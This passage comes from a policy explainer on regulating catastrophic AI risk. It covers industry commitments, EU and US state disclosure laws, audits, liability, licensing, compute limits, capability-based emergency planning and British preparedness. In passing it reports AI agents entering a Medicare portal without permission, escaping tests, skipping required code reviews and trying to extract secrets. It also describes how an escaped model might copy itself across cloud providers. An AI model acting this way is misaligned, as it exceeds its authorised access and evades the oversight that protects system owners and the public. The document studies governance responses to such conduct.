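| Set up its own team to check that models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
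| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Each company can also set its own "minimum" standards. If a competitor releases a model early, a company may weaken its promise to be careful in order to keep up.

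The dates still make the accord more useful than it was in September. In January, journalists and legislators can ask each company to name its auditor, and any company that can't will have broken a public promise.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out ways for companies to show that they are meeting existing legal duties. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A company that leaves the code still has to obey the law, so it has less to gain by leaving than it would if the commitments were purely voluntary.

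### Disclosure duties and whistleblowers

Disclosure laws require developers to publish how they manage risks and to tell the government when something goes wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against relying on checks before release, because AI systems are so complex that severe incidents become inevitable over time and audits will miss some of the causes. Reports of early failures can help other companies avoid the same mistakes.

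| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025; power to fine in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered by the main safety duties | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies with the most duties | Developers of those models | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
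| Time to report a serious incident | Promptly | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documents, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by deliberately attacking them, and assess and reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers that hold them from cyberattack. These additional duties apply even if the model is free to download. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have extra time to comply.

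The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers in late August 2026. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

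The two American laws share much of their wording. Large developers must publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, describes the safeguards and explains how the company protects unreleased models from theft. Before releasing a new model, a developer must also publish a report on its intended uses and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Every three months, large developers must also send New York a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

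A large company can treat a small fine as a business expense. For a company with $100 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $3 billion, while New York's maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million.

New York requires AI companies to report incidents within 72 hours, but the law defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law limits that term to a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian Medicare portal hurt nobody, so the company would probably not have had to report it unless the agent had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The state's new AI office can add reporting rules, so it could require companies to report near misses.

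Disclosure also fails if managers hide a problem or do not recognise it, so some laws protect employees who speak up. California's law bans retaliation against employees who warn about catastrophic risks. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill with similar protection (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Employees also need an office to report to, and without technical staff that office may be unable to distinguish a real danger from a workplace dispute.

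Congress could still override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, outlined a new version that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

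### Access before release

If a government can examine a model before criminals can use it, officials can warn hospitals and banks and help them repair the weaknesses the model could exploit. The American order of June 2026 applies to models that reach a threshold on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners, and officials help choose those partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

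The White House finished the detailed framework by the start of August but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review, or even reveal that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the review changed anything.

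A government can reasonably keep its test questions secret, because a developer that had seen them could train a model to pass. That reason does not justify hiding which models the government reviewed or whether it asked for changes.

Early access also comes too late to prevent harm during development. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was part of an internal OpenAI test, so a review just before release would not have stopped it. Because the American test covers only cyber abilities, a model dangerous in another way could fall outside the scheme.

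Officials could misuse their influence over who gets a model first. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use this influence against companies it is in conflict with. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

### External audits

Unlike a test of a model, an audit examines whether the company does what it claims. An auditor might check who can copy an unreleased model, whether staff investigate alarms, and what happens when the safety team wants to delay a launch. Because an audit can cover models still in development, it can find problems that a review before release would miss.

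*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 specialists in AI safety, infrastructure, weapons and other fields about 27 safety measures. Three stood out as both effective and technically feasible: reporting incidents and sharing security information, having models independently audited before release, and assessing risks before release.

The accord's audit requirement is much vaguer and does not specify what auditors must examine or who is qualified to do it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring accredited auditors, but the question is a good one, because the companies will choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who expects to lose a client by criticising it has a reason to be lenient.

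Companies must hire auditors by 31 December, a month before they need to have minimum standards, so the first auditors may have little to check the companies against. There is also no deadline for finishing an audit. A government could fix most of these problems by publishing an audit standard, approving the firms that may use it, and requiring auditors to send serious findings to a regulator as well as to the company's board.

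### Liability and insurance

Liability lowers risk by making developers pay for the harm they cause, and the government does not have to decide which safeguards they should use. This suits a fast-changing technology because companies usually know more than regulators about their own models. Ordinary law already allows some claims, but victims may struggle to prove that a developer's carelessness caused their loss, especially if a customer modified the model or gave an agent bad instructions. New York's law does not give victims a new right to sue.

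The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people, including victims of hacking, sue the developers and operators of AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Liability works less well for extreme risks because no company can pay more than it owns, and compulsory insurance helps only up to the amount of the cover. Suppose an accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in a year and would cost society $1 trillion, and the law requires $10 billion of cover. The expected claim is $10 million a year. A safeguard that halved the chance of an accident would reduce the company's premium by about $5 million a year but save society an expected $500 million a year. Insurance would therefore give the company only a hundredth of the incentive it should have.

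Insurers can still help by refusing to cover companies with poor security. To do so they need data on past incidents, which is another reason for governments to require reports of near misses.

### Licensing and recall

Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a regulator can stop a dangerous model without first showing that it has caused harm. The idea has unexpected support among some conservatives. Before the June order, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and organiser Amy Kremer were among those pressing for compulsory government tests. Activists on their side asked Trump to require approval of "potentially dangerous" systems (Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw, 2026, *Trump to sign order on AI oversight as security fears mount*).

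Neither the United States nor the EU has such a system for advanced models. China comes closer. Since 2023 it has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch, though much of the assessment concerns the political content of their output.

The EU relies on its power to act after a model is released. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This could work for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it would do little about one that thousands of people had already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the US commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

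The main problem with licensing is that nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is safe, so a cautious regulator might refuse every model and a weak one might approve any model with complete paperwork. Large companies could also handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. An emergency power avoids some of these problems, because officials would use it rarely and would have to identify a specific danger. Either power would need published criteria and a quick appeal to a court, to stop officials from using it to punish companies they disliked.

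### Limits on computing power or development

Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Chips are easier to count than software, so a government can use them to find out who might be training a powerful model, or to stop that training. It would need inspectors, records of chip sales and large data centres, and cooperation from the countries where the chips go.

American export controls show how hard this is. They aim to slow Chinese developers, not AI development as a whole. Chinese companies got around them by renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals on 16 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By May, the department had itself approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

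A fixed computing threshold also becomes outdated. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. After three years, developers could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with an eighth as many, and the new model would fall outside the California and New York laws. Regulators can lower the threshold, but then it will cover more harmless models too.

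Some politicians want to limit development directly. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Existing agents have entered systems without permission, so the scope of the ban would depend on how many criteria a model had to meet.

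A pause in AI development is the only measure here that could prevent a danger nobody knows how to test for. It is also the most likely to fail if only one country adopts it, because development could continue elsewhere. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Countries would need those tools before they could verify a pause.

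### If-then commitments

Governments can vary how strict they are with different models. Under an if-then commitment, as in the earlier example of DNA suppliers, a safeguard applies once a model shows a certain ability. The June order works this way for cyber abilities. The thresholds in the safety frameworks that California and New York require can do the same, and New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework.

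A commitment on hacking might work as follows:

1. **The test.** Before release, a model tries to break into 50 simulated company networks without human help.
2. **The threshold.** The commitment applies if the model succeeds on at least 20% of them.
3. **The safeguard.** The developer lets only approved security teams use the model for 30 days, so that they can repair the weaknesses it finds.
4. **The fallback.** If the developer cannot keep other people out, it does not release the model at all.

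Suppose the model breaks into eight of the 50 networks. Its score of 16% is well below the threshold, so the safeguard does not apply. But 50 networks is a small sample, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 28%. The score also depends on the rules of the test, such as how many attempts the model gets at each network. If it has a 16% chance at each attempt and gets three independent attempts, its chance of breaking into a given network is 1 − 0.84³, or about 41%, which is far above the threshold.

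Whoever designs the test therefore has considerable control over the result. The developer knows the model best but may lose money if the safeguard applies. Government testers have less reason to want a low score, but they need access and may not know how to get the best performance from the model. An outside auditor has a conflict of interest because the developer pays for the audit. Under the state laws, the developer also chooses the threshold, so it can avoid breaking its framework by setting the threshold very high.

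It would be sensible for a government institute to set the test's threshold and rules, and for the developer to run the test with an independent observer present. The rules should allow several attempts, since a real attacker would try more than once. A 10% threshold would give a margin for error. Developers would also need to repeat the test during training and whenever they gave the model better tools, because a score from before release can soon be out of date.

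### Which measures did experts think were feasible?

In January and February 2025, a panel of American experts assessed 11 types of legal and policy measure over three rounds and thought voluntary measures had much better prospects than compulsory ones (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 2026). RAND, which published the study, says the panel had 24 members. ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary of the study gives 16, perhaps because some people did not complete every round.

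The two most promising types of measures were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what ranked lowest. The experts grew more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds, and thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years.

The mandatory measures scored badly on feasibility largely because of American politics at the time, though the experts saw practical obstacles too. Disclosure incentives and voluntary standards scored better because companies and states could introduce them without the federal government. For example, a company can pay outsiders who find flaws in its models, and a state can protect researchers from lawsuits when they test a model in good faith. Voluntary standards could also later become the basis for mandatory ones.

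The panel expected the measures to work best on AI developers, with an average effectiveness score of 3.3, compared with 3.0 for well-meaning users and 2.3 for malicious ones. A reporting rule will not deter someone planning an attack, so the best way to constrain malicious users is probably through the developers whose models they need.

A measure with a low feasibility score could still work if a government adopted it. Independent audits, for example, may well be effective but hard to get through Congress. The 76 specialists surveyed in 2024 rated audits among the best measures, but they were judging technical feasibility.

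#### Do the ratings still hold?

Since the panel met, California and New York have passed disclosure laws, the EU has gained the power to fine developers, and six leading companies have promised to hire auditors. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

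These events support part of the panel's judgement. Nearly all the American progress came from states and voluntary promises, as the panel expected. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI safety law by early December, but the panel's forecast covers several more years.

The panel's low rating for mandatory audits now looks too pessimistic, but passing them would still be hard. With 56 seats in the Senate, the Democrats need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house, including about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Trahan may also lose her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes to the FRONTIER Act by the end of November. Congress could realistically pass mandatory audits with support from both parties in the next two years, but compulsory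 licensing or a pause on development still looks unlikely.

A measure's feasibility can change quickly after a major incident, so officials should not use a survey from early 2025 to rule one out in 2027. Repeating the survey would be cheap, and the results would be more useful if respondents judged separately whether a measure would work, whether a regulator could run it, and whether legislators would pass it.

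### Is it too early to regulate?

Opponents of early regulation argue that nobody knows how large the risks are, so governments may choose the wrong rules and be unable to repeal them. Some warnings about these risks come from companies with products to sell. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, suggested that talk of human extinction could be part of their marketing, but added that companies should not sell systems they consider very dangerous.

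Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid permanent, detailed rules, but not to avoid measures such as testing and incident reports, which help governments find out how large the risks are. LawAI, a legal research organisation, uses the term "radical optionality" for policies that keep governments' choices open while the future of AI is unclear. For example, a regulator might build up a testing team and get emergency powers now, but leave licensing until there is better evidence for it.

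The second argument is that regulation delays useful products. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. Its president, Matt Schruers, also warned that conflicting state rules could be especially expensive for small businesses. This concern is fair for many AI laws, but the main duties in the California and New York safety laws apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue.

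The cost of delay varies greatly from one measure to another. If a new model would bring $12 billion in benefits a year, a 30-day wait costs about $1 billion. The wait is worth it if it cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. A two-year pause would cost $24 billion for this model alone, so it would need to cut the chance by at least 2.4 percentage points.

The third argument is that strict rules at home would let foreign rivals, especially China, take the lead. This argument is weakest against rules on what companies can sell, because those rules can apply to foreign companies too. The EU sent its August questions to Chinese developers as well as American ones. Security rules may even protect a country's lead by making its models harder to steal, and a 30-day review delays a developer by at most 30 days.

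The competition argument is much stronger against limits on development. A country that stopped development alone would give up some of its influence over the technology and might not reduce the worldwide risk at all. Before stopping, a government would need an agreement with its main rivals and a way to check that they were keeping to it.

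## Preparing for the failure of prevention and testing the plans

Even very successful prevention leaves some risk. If a programme cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe over thirty years falls from about 26% to 14%. A government also needs response capacity, meaning the people, equipment, legal powers and plans to limit the harm once a disaster has begun.

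Some preventive measures for AI also depend on governments being able to respond when prevention fails. Mengesha and colleagues point out that laws requiring developers to report serious incidents assume that somebody in government can work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage. Developers' if-then commitments have a similar gap, because they commit the company, but not the state, to act when a model crosses a threshold. After AI agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for "clear plans for responding when the unexpected happens" and warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

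### Why a plan for one scenario transfers badly

Officials often write a response plan around the scenario they consider most likely. But disasters can differ in so many ways that even the most likely scenario probably won't happen as written. Suppose officials describe ten versions of an AI emergency and think the most likely one has a 20% chance of being the one that occurs. A plan that works only for that version would have an 80% chance of failing.

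Small differences between the emergency officials planned for and the one that happens can undermine a plan, because its actions depend on specific details. Britain found this when it had prepared for influenza and faced a coronavirus. A plan for an escaped AI model might rely on one cloud company switching off the computers the model is using. If the model has copied itself to computers at five companies in three countries, officials will need contacts and legal powers that nobody has arranged.

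Nobody can plan for every emergency, but very different emergencies require many of the same actions. Defence planners have long used this idea, called capability-based planning, and Mengesha and colleagues have adapted it to AI.

### Planning around capabilities

The method has five steps:

1. Officials build a varied library of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of AI emergency: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class they picked three features with two possible values and looked for a scenario to fit every combination, which gives 2 × 2 × 2, or eight. For cyberattacks, the features are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether a human approves the crucial action.
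2. They list the capabilities a government might need. Each one combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power".
3. For each capability in each scenario, they ask three yes-or-no questions. Does it apply, meaning that the scenario creates a need for it? Could a competent government deploy it in time without special preparation? Is it necessary, meaning that the response would fail without it and nothing else could replace it?
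4. They score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A 3 for side effects means that the harm would last for years or fall on people who faced little of the original danger.
5. They apply a decision rule that reflects what the government wants, such as measures that help in many scenarios or measures that could end a crisis.

The features in the first step are meant to stop planners from choosing the scenarios they already worry about. In the 2000s, the US government based a national list of capabilities on 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. So the list leaned towards terrorism, and the old scenarios kept shaping it long after the threats had changed.

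An example with invented ratings shows how the steps fit together. In it, a government is considering a standing response team, a legal and technical arrangement for cutting off computing power, and a stockpile of respirators. The table omits the three combinations where the capability does not apply, such as respirators against an escaped AI model.

| Scenario | Capability | Deployable without preparation? | Necessary? | Effectiveness | Side effects |
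|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped AI model | Response team | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Escaped AI model | Computing cut-off | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Engineered virus | Response team | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Engineered virus | Respirators | No | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| AI attack on hospital computers | Response team | Yes | No | 2 | 1 |
| AI attack on hospital computers | Computing cut-off | No | No | 2 | 3 |

The cut-off has severe side effects in the last row because other hospitals use the same cloud company. Three of the rules that Mengesha and colleagues tested give these results:

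| Decision rule | Response team | Computing cut-off | Respirators |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regrets: effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of 2 or less | 3 of 3 scenarios | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Decisive only: effectiveness of 3, side effects of 2 or less | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| No substitute: necessary, with effectiveness of at least 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

A government that wants to avoid regrets would start with the team, while one that wants only decisive measures would choose the other two instead. The deployability column shows what has to exist beforehand. Officials could assemble a team after a virus appeared, but an escaped AI model might spread too quickly for them to assemble one in time.

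The cut-off and the respirators tie under every rule in the table only because the library contains just one engineered-virus scenario. If planners added two more virus scenarios with the same ratings, the respirators would pass the no-regrets rule in three of the five scenarios and the cut-off in one, even though the real dangers would be the same. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the mix of scenarios acts as a hidden set of weights. They leave out explicit weights because those would bring back the disputed probabilities that the method is meant to avoid.

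### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves instead of using a panel of outside experts. They therefore treat the results as an illustration.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions met in only 4% of scenarios. Containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%, more than any other capability. Coordination therefore seems to help in most emergencies but rarely ends them.

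Twelve of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. The gap between what a government would need and what it could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing agencies could do more.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities necessary, so the whole response could fail if any one of them were missing. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 worked would be about 28%. This result depends heavily on how strictly the raters understood "necessary", since a response missing one capability might still save many lives.

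Repeating the exercise properly would take 5,460 assessments, because three raters would each have to rate all 1,820 combinations of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios. AI models could do some of the rating, but researchers would first have to check their ratings against those of human experts. Even a complete matrix would only rank capabilities. Officials would still have to work out which ones their country already has, how to divide a budget between them, and when to invest.

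Governments can choose a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, and check that it has working relationships with the companies and foreign regulators it would need to call. This is the least expensive recommendation in the study and the one that depends least on the study's ratings. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, governments built these relationships after the crisis had started.

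### What Britain assesses and rehearses

Britain already plans partly around capabilities. In *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office reports that officials reviewed all 23 of the government's national response capabilities against its reasonable worst-case scenarios. For the first time, the review included a red team, a group assigned to find faults. A parallel assessment of local emergency planners has covered capabilities such as evacuation and dealing with large numbers of deaths, and helped departments find gaps between local and national plans.

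The national assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot see which capabilities are weak. Mengesha and colleagues consider it the best existing place to plan for sudden AI emergencies but say it lacks a set of AI scenarios. The government is also reviewing its main risk assessment so that officials can consider several scenarios for a risk, with changes due from 2027.

An assessment relies on what officials believe they could do, and an exercise tests that belief in practice. Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, ran over three main days and involved national departments, the devolved governments, local planners, businesses and charities. Its early findings fed into a pandemic strategy published in March 2026. The Cabinet Office was aiming to produce the full report in winter 2026.

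The government plans to hold its largest home defence exercise in decades, Operation Albiston Shadow, in 2027. Ministers and hundreds of officials will probably take part over several days, according to the Cabinet Office. They will practise responding to hybrid attacks, in which a hostile state combines methods such as sabotage and hacking. The government is also updating its "War Books" for the first time since 2004. These are the classified plans for how departments would respond to threats against the country.

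The exact scenario for the 2027 exercise will stay secret. Secrecy is reasonable if it stops participants from rehearsing their answers and hostile states from learning about weaknesses, but it also prevents the public from knowing whether the exercise will test an engineered disease or an AI system out of control. The number of participants is a poor measure of an exercise's quality. Participants may learn more from a smaller exercise if the organisers change the scenario halfway through and require a lawyer to draft the actual shutdown order.

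#### An imaginary AI-enabled pandemic

In February 2025, NTI and the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political and military leaders, ran a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imaginary emergency. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, by O'Prey and Teran, describes the exercise's scenario, in which extremists use AI to engineer an enterovirus, a type of virus that includes polio. The virus causes more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths, a fatality rate of about 7%, which is nearly three times the rate in Britain's pandemic scenario.

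The resulting report concluded that existing security arrangements were not equipped for AI-enabled biological threats and that governments needed an official international forum to discuss them. It recommended funding research on safeguards, setting up AI safety institutes, sharing good practice between countries and using AI to improve biosecurity.

Most of these recommendations concern prevention, so the exercise is weak evidence about whether any country could cope with such a pandemic. It is also weak evidence about how likely such a pandemic is. The report calls the scenario plausible because technical experts and counterterrorism specialists found it so, and acting it out does not make it more probable. Tabletop exercises are cheap to run and better at revealing problems such as participants not knowing whom to call, but they don't test the physical movement of equipment.

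### Medical stockpiles

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) suggest using medical stockpiles as one measure of a country's ability to cope with a biological attack. When they tried their method on Australia, they found the country might benefit from better stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies. But without an agreed standard of resilience, it was difficult to judge how much would be enough.

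A planning scenario can supply that standard. In Britain's pandemic scenario, about 1.34 million people are hospitalised. If each patient stays for ten days and staff use ten respirators per patient per day, hospitals need 134 million respirators. If respirators last five years in storage, the government has to replace about 27 million a year, even without an emergency. If its warehouses can send out 2 million a day, delivering them all takes 67 days. An auditor who checked only the number in storage would miss the problems with replacement and delivery.

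Items that help against many diseases are more useful to store. Respirators work against most diseases that spread through the air, while an antiviral drug may work against only one group of viruses. Governments can't store a vaccine against a virus that nobody has made yet, so for engineered diseases it may be better to pay for spare manufacturing capacity. Hospitals need a different kind of reserve for AI incidents, such as offline copies of patient records and staff who have practised working without computers.

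### AI incidents and near misses

On 12 October 2026, British ministers announced work on AI-agent incidents that the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the culture and digital department will do jointly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The government will also use advanced AI more to find weaknesses in its own computer systems. Two pilots had already helped it find and fix over 1,000.

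Ministers were less definite about reporting near misses. The Cabinet Office said the government would look at how to identify and report them, and would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for services such as hospitals, energy and water. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the package contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

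Within days, ministers proposed a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and penalise those that refused (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Smith complained that ministers had introduced such a broad power at the last main stage for amendments, with little time for debate.

Miller says in *Cyber security* that the clause is too narrow. The clause lets the government gather information when a loss of oversight or control over an AI agent has caused an incident, but companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Both criticisms could be right, because a power can be very broad and still be unusable until an incident triggers it.

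The House of Commons considered the clause and the Lords' other changes on 24 November, the date given in Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill was still not law at the start of December. It would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

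Polo warned that the duty to report might fall only on the operators of essential services, who are the victims, and not on AI companies. Victims may not know of an incident. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, and TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A 24-hour deadline for victims would achieve little in such cases unless developers had a similar duty.

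The law also needs a sensible definition of a near miss. Miller's company found its own agents changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and, in one case, trying to obtain secrets from live systems before its defences stopped them. If companies had to report every skipped review, regulators would have too many reports to read. A rule covering any attempt to get around a security control or obtain secret data would catch the most serious of these cases.

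An opposition amendment from February, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), would have required anyone reporting an incident to state whether an AI system had failed in a way not seen before in that sector, even if somebody had prevented the harm. This would help regulators notice new dangers, though companies would need to know about one another's failures to judge what was new.

### Why a quiet decade proves little

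Near misses are valuable partly because catastrophes are too rare for governments to judge prevention by counting them. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% (0.99¹⁰). If prevention has halved the risk to 0.5%, the chance is about 95% (0.995¹⁰). A decade without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that prevention has reduced the risk.

Suppose a minister initially sees a 50% chance that a programme has halved the risk of a catastrophe and a 50% chance that it has done nothing. After ten years without a catastrophe, the minister should be about 51% confident that the programme works. Reaching 75% would take about 218 such years.

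A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but not conclusive. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 9.6% at the higher risk and 4.9% at the lower one. If one happened, the minister's confidence in the programme should fall only from 50% to about 34%, because a catastrophe can happen even when the programme is effective.

Counting near misses can show sooner whether the risk has fallen, because near misses are more common than catastrophes. If there are 300 near misses for every catastrophe, a yearly risk of 1% means about 30 near misses in a decade. Halving the risk would reduce that to about 15, a drop that is unlikely to happen by chance. This works only if near misses have the same causes as catastrophes and companies keep reporting them at the same rate. If companies stopped reporting half of them, the count would also fall to 15.

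### A checklist for judging a national system

Because a quiet record says so little, anyone judging a government's preparations has to look at the preparations themselves.

| What to look for | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| **A named owner:** one minister has to answer for each risk and each gap in the plan | Officials name a committee, or two departments each name the other |
| **Funded actions:** each promise has a budget, a deadline and a result that outsiders can check | The plan is full of words like "explore" and "consider", with no sums or dates |
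| **Tested powers:** officials have practised using the power, including the legal steps and the call to the company | Nobody can name the law they would use, or exercises start after permission has been given |
| **Independent findings, published and acted on:** outsiders choose what to examine, and ministers reply by a fixed date | Reports stay internal, or the same fault appears in one exercise after another |

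By this standard, Britain is better prepared for pandemics than for AI emergencies. It has put about £1 billion into health protection measures and held a national pandemic exercise. It has £40 million for a unit to handle incidents involving AI agents, but officials are still working out how to respond to them, so there is no finished plan to test.

Unclear responsibility is a wider weakness. The UK Parliament's joint committee on the National Security Strategy found "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments were responsible for which parts of national security. It was also unsure whether the government had provided enough money for its commitments. Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what capabilities the whole government needs for AI emergencies.

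A country that depends on foreign AI developers needs to test its powers over AI especially carefully. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testing was complete. Britain had regained access by mid-October, but a similar delay during an emergency could be very harmful. An exercise could check whether officials can reach the right person at an American company at night, and what they would do if the company refused to help.

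Independent scrutiny has begun slowly. The Cabinet Office piloted a panel of outside experts in December 2025. In April 2026, the minister Dan Jarvis said the full programme would cover the most significant risks in the classified assessment (Parallel Parliament, *UK Resilience Academy*, 2026). The joint committee has asked for yearly progress reports on the government's resilience plan (UK Parliament). When the Pegasus report comes out, the committee's members could pick one failure and ask which minister is fixing it, with what money, and when somebody will repeat the test.
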